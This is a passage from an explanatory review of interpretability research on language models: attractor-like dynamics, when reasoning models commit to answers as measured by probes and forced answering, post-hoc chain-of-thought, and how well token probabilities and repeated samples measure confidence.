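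Correction at layer 20 also rose from 3 of 24 trials to 8 of 24 when the patch covered four steps instead of one. A deep basin would produce this pattern, but so would a model that usually answers falsely, if each extra step supplied more information from a true run. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

In the study's last analysis, a probe of the hidden states before the model began to answer predicted how often each prompt would lead to a false answer, with a correlation of 0.776. But within each type of prompt, the predictions were close to useless for invented entities and false premises, and weak for factual questions. The probe had mostly learned to distinguish types of prompt. Akarlar grouped the states into five clusters but describes the divisions between them as soft.

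Finlayson and colleagues provide a more striking example of one intervention affecting everything that follows. They asked Llama why the sky is blue and steered only the first position of its response into the region associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the hidden states of later tokens mostly fell in the refusal region too. But the intervention also changed the text, and a response that opens with a refusal would normally continue as one. To show that the state itself persists, researchers would have to steer the first position, force the steered and unsteered runs to contain the same words, and check whether the steered model is still more likely to refuse.

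### Input-driven and self-generated change

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* tests a condition that attractor accounts of the brain assume: that activity changes largely under its own influence. It describes each new state as:

next state = A × current state + B × input + noise

Here A and B are matrices fitted to the data. The input-driven share is the fraction of variance in the next state that the input alone explains. The autonomous share is the additional fraction that the current state explains. The study applied this analysis to recordings from rats and monkeys and to five language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For the models, it tracked the hidden state at a given depth across the last 12 tokens of a statement and used the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, as the input.

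| System | Input-driven share | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Five language models | 0.48 to 0.56 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

By this measure, the brain recordings were driven mostly by their own dynamics and the language models mostly by their input, but the result depends on how many numbers describe the input. The original analysis used two for the brain and eight for the models. In the two models rechecked with only two numbers, the input-driven share fell from nearly 0.6 to about 0.2, which changed the classification of both to "autonomous". Expanding the rats' input to eight numbers raised their input-driven share only from 0.09 to 0.14.

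The original difference remains when eight numbers describe the input for both the models and the rats, but the comparison is still uneven. The models' eight numbers summarise the actual tokens, while the rats' eight are different functions of the time and the size of the offered reward and leave out signals from other brain regions. Some of what counts as autonomous in the rats may therefore come from input that nobody recorded.

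A large autonomous share doesn't imply an attractor, because a state that slowly decays to a single resting point also depends mostly on its own past. The models' autonomous share is ambiguous for a different reason. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so neighbouring states can be predictable from each other even if they never settle.

To isolate the effect of architecture, the study trained small networks from scratch on a version of the rats' clicks task. Three designs were recurrent and three were feedforward, including a transformer, and all six reached nearly the same accuracy. The study then used the largest eigenvalue of A to estimate how slowly a disturbance fades. With an eigenvalue of 0.90, about 35% of a disturbance remains after ten steps, and with 0.93, about 48% remains.

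This persistence rose more at commitment in the recurrent networks than in the feedforward ones. The difference was clearest when the network had to wait after the last click before answering, where all three recurrent designs showed a larger typical rise than any feedforward design. When the clicks continued to the end, only one recurrent design exceeded the best feedforward one. The networks can therefore solve the same task equally well with different internal dynamics.

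The waiting task also suggests why a transformer might not need an attractor. A recurrent network must hold its choice after the clicks stop, whereas the feedforward networks still had the clicks in their input. A language model can likewise attend to the question and to what it has written.

The study tested whether persistence rose when language models generated their answers and found no statistically significant rise. But the uncertainty intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, while the rise in the rats' frontal cortex and striatum was about 0.016, so the test was far too imprecise to show whether the models differ from the rats in this respect.

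### Attractors or a sharp function?

The table compares the evidence with the four tests for attractors.

| Test | Across layers | Across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Different starts converge | Partly: artificial states become more like natural ones | Not shown |
| A small push fades | The output changes little, but a return to the original state is not shown | Not shown |
| A larger push changes the outcome | Yes, at sharp boundaries | Yes for refusals, but the text changes too |
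| The same input gives different states after different histories | Not shown | Impossible without intervention, and not shown with it |

The best-supported results are the flat regions and sharp boundaries between layers, which a steep input-output function also produces. The two accounts predict different responses to repeated pushes. In the double-well stack, a push of 0.6 lowers x from 1 to 0.4. Four layers later x has recovered to 0.99, so a second push of the same size lowers it only to 0.39, and it recovers again if enough layers remain. If both pushes come at once, x falls to −0.2 and goes on to −1. In a stack that leaves x unchanged until a final steep step, the two pushes lower x to −0.2 however far apart they are, so the answer always changes. None of these studies varied the spacing of pushes.

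An attractor would also gradually erase differences in the strength of the evidence, but the logit differences that Kumaran and colleagues measured still varied with the evidence at the end of the forward pass. For those choices, the models either had no such attractors or had too few layers to settle fully.

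## When a reasoning model's answer becomes fixed

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its leading answer can change many times along the way, and commitment is the point after which it no longer changes. Anyone who reads the reasoning to learn how the model decided needs to know when commitment happens, because text written afterward may look like deliberation when it isn't. The timing is hard to measure because most of the text names no answer, so researchers need a way to find the leading answer partway through.

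### Three ways to find the leading answer

One way to study when a reasoning model's answer becomes fixed is to force it to answer early. Researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" each time, and compare the probabilities of the possible answers. This shows when the forced answer stops changing. However, the added words may push the model into an answer when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

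Another method is to train a probe to predict the model's final answer from hidden states partway through its reasoning. This leaves the text unchanged and takes little compute once the probe is trained. But an answer can be predictable before it is fixed. If a model answers "B" on 90% of its attempts at a question, a probe that always predicts "B" is right 90% of the time from the first token, even if the reasoning switches between answers on some attempts.

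Researchers can also score the possible answers at each token by computing how probable the model is to continue the text so far with "Verdict: yes" or with "Verdict: no". Both continuations start with "Verdict:", so the probability of that word cancels when the two are compared. Scoring is therefore equivalent to forcing the model to write "Verdict:" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

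Under greedy decoding, letting the model finish from partway through its reasoning can't show when its answer becomes fixed. The model would reproduce the rest of its original text from every starting point, so the answer would seem fixed from the first token.

### An exact definition of commitment

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use the scoring method to define commitment for yes-or-no questions. At each token they compute the log-odds between the two answers:

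δ = log P(continuation that means "yes") − log P(continuation that means "no")

If one of the two has to follow, δ = 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for "yes". The commitment time is the first token before the visible answer that meets three conditions:

1. δ favours the answer that the model eventually gives.
2. The size of δ is at least 2.
3. δ does not change sign again before the answer appears.

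The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to the visible answer. Suppose δ is 3, −1, 1, 2.5, 1.5 and 4 at the first six tokens, and "yes" appears at the seventh. The first token does not count as commitment because δ later changes sign, and the third does not count because 1 is too small. Commitment comes at the fourth token, so the lead is 3 tokens. The later drop to 1.5 does not change this, because only the sign has to stay the same.

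Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, on short templates. In the parity task, the model had to add four numbers in steps, write "even" or "odd", and then give a verdict on whether the total was even. They also ran a stricter version and scored it only after checking that a program could find the answer in every response.

| Task | Average position of the answer, main run | Average lead, main run | Average lead, stricter run |
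|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 43 tokens | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Parity, reworded prompt | 54 tokens | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Parity, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 tokens | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which of two sums is larger | 37 tokens | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The lead averaged 17 to 31 tokens in the main run but was much shorter in the stricter one. In the parity template, the word "even" or "odd" comes on the line before the verdict, so a lead of three or four tokens may mean only that the model had already written the answer in other words. Even in the main run, the median lead on the parity tasks was only 9 or 10 tokens, so a minority of long leads raised the average. The comparison task provides better evidence of early commitment, because its median lead for right answers was 36 tokens, almost the whole response.

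Wrong answers became fixed too. The model got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and 8 of those answers met the definition, with an average lead of 18.6 tokens. Just before the answer, the model's preference was weaker for these eight than for the right answers, with δ averaging 6.2 in size compared with 13.8. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the model can still have graded information about whether an answer is correct after that answer is fixed.

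### Every fluctuating quantity has a last reversal

We can apply this definition only after the response is finished, because nobody can know which reversal was the last until the answer appears. Any quantity that changes sign a few times has a last change, whether or not anything special happened at that moment.

A random walk illustrates the problem. Suppose δ starts at zero and moves up or down by a random amount at each token. The arcsine law, a standard result in probability, implies that the last change of sign is as likely to fall in the first half of the walk as in the second, and that it falls in the first tenth in about 20% of walks. Looking back at these walks, one would find many apparent early commitments, although nothing kept δ on one side of zero. Requiring δ to reach 2 would not remove them, because a random walk also moves far from zero.

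Zhang and colleagues show how much hindsight contributes by testing a rule that used none. The rule stopped once δ had reached a size of 2 and kept the same sign for three tokens. On the parity tasks, where δ changed sign an average of 2.4 to 6.6 times per response, the preference at that point matched the final answer only 51% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. On the comparison task, it matched 95% of the time. In the stricter run, rules tuned on other responses matched 90% to 100% of final answers, but they stopped only when the response was at least 35% to 75% complete.

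A commitment time found in retrospect therefore doesn't show that the model settled on its answer suddenly. Showing that would take further evidence, such as an unusually large change at that moment or a sudden loss of sensitivity to new information, like the one in the rats that stopped responding to clicks.

### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At each stage of the reasoning, the researchers predicted the final answer with a probe and with forced answering. They also asked another language model which answer, if any, the text so far indicated.

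Probes that read a single position performed near chance. The successful ones were attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier position and combine the hidden states at those positions. On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On the harder ones, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing even though its answer is already available internally.

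For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe and the text reader improved differed by 0.417 on the easier questions and only 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker. Model size also matters. In a family of smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the probe for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance even on the easier questions.

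Averages hide differences between responses. On 215 of 522 easier questions, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. On the other 307, the probability was below 90% at one or more steps. One question asked what a line of Python code would print. The probe came to favour the answer for Python 2, until the model's text stated at step 38 that the question specified Python 3. The text and the probe then both switched to the Python 3 answer. Across the easier questions, steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation were about twice as common in the less confident responses.

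Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop DeepSeek-R1 early. On the easier questions, stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder ones, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. The later text therefore added little accuracy on average. This is good evidence that the answer is often available early, but it doesn't show that the model could no longer have changed its answer.

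### The sentence with the largest effect

To find where an answer forms, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The questions covered mathematics, logic and science. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence after which the probability of the forced answer rises the most:

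boundary = the sentence i with the largest value of pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the probability of the answer that the model would give after sentence i. Every series has a largest rise, so the existence of a boundary is not evidence of an abrupt change, but its size can be. In 3,119 responses from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. When the logit difference rises in even steps, the softmax curve makes the two largest rises in probability nearly equal. The curve alone therefore can't explain the ratio, and something in the text must have moved the logits abruptly.

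A sudden rise in confidence could come from the result of a calculation. If the model writes "so x = 12", it can copy that result into its next forced answer, so the rise doesn't require an attractor in the hidden states. The choice of responses also favours large rises, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, as well as responses in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5.

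The boundary usually came well before the end of the reasoning, but its position depended strongly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes favoured a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. Responses with these intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same intermediate guesses, which suggests that the guesses reflect the problem rather than random variation.

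After the boundary, models often rechecked or questioned their answer without changing it. Scalena and colleagues call these steps "epiphenomenal": they accompany the answer without influencing it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics and measured how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
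|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% kept their answer | 95% kept their answer |
| 50% | 27% kept their answer | 72% kept their answer |

Errors before the boundary clearly affected the answer more, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they removed all the later text. When they changed the later numbers, they left the original working in place, where the model could still use it. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases. Intact steps after the boundary rarely change the answer, but errors in them can. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that these steps might also serve purposes that a forced answer doesn't measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

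### Decisions that are readable before reasoning starts

On some tasks, a probe can predict the final answer before the model has written anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this with five small instruction-tuned models on four yes-or-no tasks. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step:". AUROC measures how well the probe separates runs that end in "yes" from runs that end in "no", whether or not the answers are right. The table averages the results over the five models.

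| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging statements about sports | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

On tasks where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the answer could be predicted almost perfectly in advance. But reasoning helped about as much on sports questions as on logical deduction, even though the sports answers could be predicted much more accurately. Reasoning can therefore still improve accuracy when an early signal predicts the answer well.

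An answer that a probe can read in advance also isn't necessarily fixed. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the replacement was reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, which had been the most readable in advance. The probe may have been reading the model's initial assessment of the question. One of its directions corresponded to words such as "impossible" rather than to an answer label, which fits this explanation.

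Steering along the probe's direction often reversed the final answer, and more often than steering along random directions of the same length. In one example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer. In other cases, the premises it wrote were true, but the conclusion didn't follow from them. The direction therefore influences the answer, but the researchers applied it at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself, so part of the effect may come from pushing the model towards "yes" or "no" at the end. Steering rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tested.

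Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models. They studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a search function, or respond without one. Before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks for both models. The probe's AUROC fell to a low about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

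The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the model has a strong initial tendency, but some predictions changed. The prompt also lists the available tools, and the right choice depends largely on whether one of them suits the request. A probe could therefore predict most decisions before the model made them by detecting whether a suitable tool was listed.

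At the strongest settings, steering made Qwen call a tool in 53% to 62% of cases where it originally hadn't, and stopped 26% to 49% of its original calls. For GLM, the corresponding ranges were 21% to 79% and 11% to 58%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one case, Qwen had correctly explained that it had no tool for playing a song, but under steering it called a function that set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues also applied the steering throughout the response, so the experiment shows that the direction can cause a tool call, but doesn't establish that the decision was complete before the reasoning began.

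### Preferences that keep changing

In longer tasks, a model's preference can reverse several times. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model could always see the whole grid. It reasoned in text before each move, and the researchers forced it to choose one of the four directions at many points during that reasoning.

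Across 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before it became stable. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, so the preference changed often but didn't settle especially late. In the 753 decisions where the text explicitly settled on a move, the forced choice had typically already been stable for 523 tokens. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same at points before the text had proposed any move, so the model wasn't merely repeating a move it had already named.

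The agent's preference settled gradually. Okcu and colleagues measured it about 77 times per decision, and the chance that it changed between one measurement and the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth. A random walk between two options, measured 77 times, would reverse about five times, and its median last reversal would come halfway through. Its chance of reversing between measurements would fall from about 16% to 4%. The comparison is rough because the agent had four options, but the pattern doesn't require a mechanism that locks the choice in place.

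A direct test also found no such lock. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning asserting that the second-favourite move was correct. This always changed the forced choice when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and changed it in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of all cases. Stronger preferences were therefore harder to overturn, but unlike the rats' choices, the agent's preference could still be changed by new input after it became stable.

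Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, report a case where the decision seems to form late. An assistant based on Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 achieved from the conversation's text alone. The probe's AUROC stayed close to that text-only level through most of the reasoning, then rose sharply at the end and was 0.976 after the reasoning finished.

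Training and prompting can change when the answer becomes fixed. When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997. But they warn that a probe placed after the reasoning may be detecting the explanation the model has just written, so the late jump could partly reflect text that states the decision. By that stage, the probability of the decision token is close to 1 even if the reasoning is corrupted, so this probability is of limited use as a measure of confidence.

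Mendi and Bent tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by cutting it short and comparing the effect with that of neutral filler of the same length. The filler changed even more decisions, so disrupting the usual format caused much of the effect. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning brought decisions closer to those made with all of it, so the content also had a modest effect of its own.

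### A decision or the next word

A probe can also appear to detect a decision when it has only detected the word the model is about to write. Suppose a model's reasoning reads, "It could be Bob, but the second rule excludes him, so it must be Carol." Just before each name, the hidden state has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name, and "Carol" is also the final answer. A probe that performs well just before "Carol" may therefore have detected a settled decision or just the next name.

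In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) train one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer, to separate the two. Both probes use the token just before the model first names a distractor, a candidate that isn't the final answer. The main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidates. In the main analysis, the right answer had not yet appeared in the reasoning by that token. The table gives each probe's accuracy, with the chance level in brackets.

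| Model and task | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The logical deduction result is weaker evidence, because some of its positions come after the model has named the answer. But the difference on DecisionDepth is very large. The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was at chance (0.182) sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after.

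The hidden states may have contained the final answer despite the probe's low scores. Han and colleagues checked the probe's sensitivity by adding a vector for the right answer to Qwen's hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, accuracy rose to 0.317, and at a thirtieth it was 0.249. The probe could have missed a weaker signal or one that the model encodes in another way.

An exploratory patching experiment on the same puzzles also indicated that the model could name a different candidate without choosing it. Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Some effect on the next word is unsurprising, since the full hidden state before a word contains what the model needs to write it. But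 the final answer changed in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% without any replacement.

Han and colleagues found the opposite order with another model and task, Qwen3-8B answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU with reasoning switched on. They used an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, and again looked at positions where the next letter mentioned was not the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, and the probe for the next letter by only 0.230. Even before the text had mentioned any letter, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.402. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

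The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the two experiments. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the second method's probe for the next candidate did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. They therefore can't identify what reverses the order.

These results matter most for earlier studies that probed the model just before it produced its decision, because a probe for the decision and a probe for the next output would score almost equally well there. Mendi and Bent's AUROC of 0.976 comes from the end of the reasoning, just before the token for speaking or staying silent. Their figure of 0.997, for the model trained to decide directly, comes from a position where the decision is the next token. Esakkiraja and colleagues' near-perfect scores also come from the end of the reasoning.

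This objection applies less to the findings of Boppana and colleagues. In their multiple-choice tasks, models rarely write an answer's letter before the conclusion, forced answering supported the probe's results, and Qwen3-8B's final answer was readable before any letter appeared. Their evidence that answers are available early therefore holds up, although a model may still change its answer. An imminent answer can't explain the scores of probes placed before the reasoning, because the next words are the start of the reasoning. But these probes may still be reading evidence in the question that favours one answer.

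The other timing studies measured commitment from the probabilities of possible answers, so confusing two probe targets doesn't directly undermine them. For studies that use probes, Han and colleagues recommend training a second probe for the next candidate at the same positions, which takes little extra work. They advise treating the first probe as evidence of a decision only if it still predicts the final answer when the next candidate differs from that answer.

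## Token probabilities and repeated samples as measures of confidence

Once a reasoning model has reached an answer, it usually gives the final answer token a probability close to 1, so that probability is a poor measure of whether the answer is right. In simpler settings, token probabilities can be well calibrated, even though nobody trained the model to report its confidence. Both results follow from how models learn to predict text.

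### Why predicting text favours calibration

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The penalty for each token is the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A base model is one that has had only pretraining.

Suppose that after one kind of question the text continues with "A" 70% of the time and with "B" 30% of the time. If the model gives A the probability p, its average loss is:

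loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. It is lowest when the model's probability p equals the actual frequency, 0.7.

Calibrated probabilities don't prevent false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated base model will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and test the classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. Then:

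error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and in the training text. It is small if the model is calibrated. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, the classifier can only guess, so its error rate is about 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so V/E is about 0.003, and the model will be wrong almost every time it names a date.

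If a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the reader sees only the one date it samples.

### From tokens to meanings

Token probabilities are hard to interpret when the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) therefore defines confidence by the meaning of an answer rather than its wording. The researchers sample 50 responses to a question at temperature 1 and group those that give the same answer. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most common answer is right. For example, among questions where the share is 70%, that answer should be right 70% of the time.

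Their main theorem is that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated if and only if its log loss can't be lowered by multiplying the probability of every wording of the most common answer by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor depends only on the semantic confidence.

For example, suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that answer's total probability from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the loss by 0.154 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.288 when it is wrong. On average, the loss falls by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023. A similar adjustment would lower the loss of any miscalibrated model.

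To explain why training would find the improvement, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Existing theory only partly supports this assumption. Lowering the probability of an eventual answer isn't always easy, because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely, it may have to change the probability of the response's first word, several words before the name. A second theorem shows that this adjustment takes only a small extra computation if the model can already estimate, at each point in the response, how likely it is to end up with its most common answer. This doesn't require an estimate of whether that answer is right.

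The theory therefore predicts semantic calibration in base models when they can estimate from the question alone which answers they are likely to give. This condition should hold for a question about the capital of France but not for a long calculation, where the model has to work through the steps before it can predict its answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

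| Model | Form of the response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A word, phrase or sentence | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought, mathematics | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | A word, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain of thought, school mathematics | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Chain of thought, mostly competition mathematics | Overconfident |

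Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. On mathematics, they were calibrated when they answered directly but miscalibrated when they reasoned first, so the subject matter did not cause the miscalibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small additions to five Qwen base models to predict, from the question alone, how the original model's answers would be distributed. Where this prediction was poor, calibration tended to be poor too. The worst cases were the chain-of-thought responses and the smallest model's full sentences. This correlation across 15 combinations of model and response style supports the mechanism but does not isolate it. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training text. The researchers expect it to fail on common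 misconceptions, where the training text often favours the wrong answer.

### A probability of 0.99 for a 60% answer

A worked example shows how reasoning can separate token probability from confidence in the answer. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains on a question end in A and 40% end in B, and that each chain gives its own conclusion a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of A is:

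P(A) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

After a chain of reasoning that concludes A, the answer token A has a probability of 0.99. By then the model has committed to its answer, so the token probability measures how well the answer agrees with the reasoning already written. The entropy of the answer is 0.97 bits before the reasoning and 0.08 bits after it, so over 90% of the uncertainty comes from which chain the model happens to write.

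If A is the right answer, 60% of responses are right, but every response has a confidence of 0.99. Over many such questions, ECE is 0.39, the difference between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same score.

This can happen even if the model predicts text perfectly. In text written by people, the line after "so x = 12" nearly always repeats the 12, whether or not the working contains a mistake. A probability of 0.99 for "12" can therefore be accurate as a prediction of the next token but too high as an estimate of whether 12 is correct. When a question stands alone, the token that usually follows it in the training text is more often the right answer, so calibration about the next token and calibration about the answer coincide.

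Random sampling alone can lead different chains to different answers, so the example does not require an attractor inside the model either. The graded information is missing from the final probability but remains in the distribution over chains, which anyone can estimate by asking the model the same question repeatedly.

This estimate is noisy. With 10 samples, the observed share of A has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around its true value of 60%, and B is the more common answer about one time in six. With 50 samples, the standard deviation falls to 7 points.

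The share of samples that agree can also differ from the probability that the most common answer is right. Suppose that 60% of a model's samples are correct on every question of a certain kind. A single response is then right 60% of the time, but the most common answer is right every time, so the 0.6 understates how far to trust it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned about school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right but often won by a modest margin. Agreement can also overstate how far to trust an answer, because if every chain of reasoning makes the same mistake, all the samples will agree on a wrong answer.

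### Exploring alternatives within one response

A single long response can also reveal some of this variation if the model considers several answers before choosing one. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether such reasoning improves stated confidence. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, 270 factual and mathematical questions and asked for an answer with a percentage. To control how long it reasoned, they cut the reasoning off at a fixed length or, if the model stopped early, added "Wait," to make it continue.

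They compared stated confidence with semantic entropy. To compute the entropy, they sampled 10 answers to each question without reasoning, grouped them by meaning and took the entropy of the group sizes. With natural logarithms, a split of six to four gives 0.67. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether an answer is right, with accuracy in brackets. The last two columns use similar numbers of tokens.

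| Questions | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 0.56 (39%) | 0.72 (55%) | 0.88 (37%) |
| Factual | 0.66 (51%) | 0.84 (53%) | 0.89 (47%) |
| Mathematical | 0.59 (27%) | 0.73 (56%) | 0.86 (25%) |

With much longer reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence over all questions rose as high as 0.88. The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy on them but made its confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, reasoning more than doubled accuracy, so stated confidence with and without reasoning was measured on different sets of answers. The comparison with semantic entropy has the same problem, because semantic entropy was measured on the most common of ten answers given without reasoning.

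Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning, without the final answer or confidence percentage, to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers the reasoning mentioned and estimated the probability that DeepSeek would give each one. The entropy of these probabilities predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They conclude that DeepSeek has no internal sense of uncertainty that it can report directly, and that its confidence is reliable only after it has written out the alternatives.

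The results support the weaker claim that a reader can estimate confidence from the reasoning text about as well as the model reports it. The reader's and the model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ordered the answers differently. The prompt also told DeepSeek to reconsider its confidence throughout its reasoning, and one published example includes the sentence "My confidence is high". The reader may therefore have used remarks about confidence as well as the range of alternatives, and those remarks could have come from an internal signal. Podolak and Verma didn't examine the hidden states, so the model's poor confidence reports without reasoning don't show that those states lack the information. Their conclusions also rest on one model and a small set of questions.

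### Confidence changes after accuracy levels off

Token probabilities also change from layer to layer as the model processes a question. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) used the logit lens to read the answer to four-option questions after every layer of Phi-2, a small language model. Accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. Calibration error (ECE) kept rising until about layer 28 as the model became overconfident, then fell over the last few layers while accuracy barely changed. Three other models, from the Llama and Mistral families, showed a similar trend.

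This fits poorly with the idea that the layers push each answer towards a fixed, extreme state, because such an attractor would leave confidence high once the answer was settled. However, accuracy could stay level while individual answers were still changing, if as many switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The logit lens may also be inaccurate for the earlier layers.

Joshi and colleagues averaged the directions in which Phi-2's last three layers changed the residual stream, then added a small multiple of that average to the stream. This lowered expected calibration error without reducing accuracy, and a direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other subjects. It did not transfer to Mistral or Llama 2. The correction was also harder to identify on reasoning tasks, where accuracy improved gradually across the layers.

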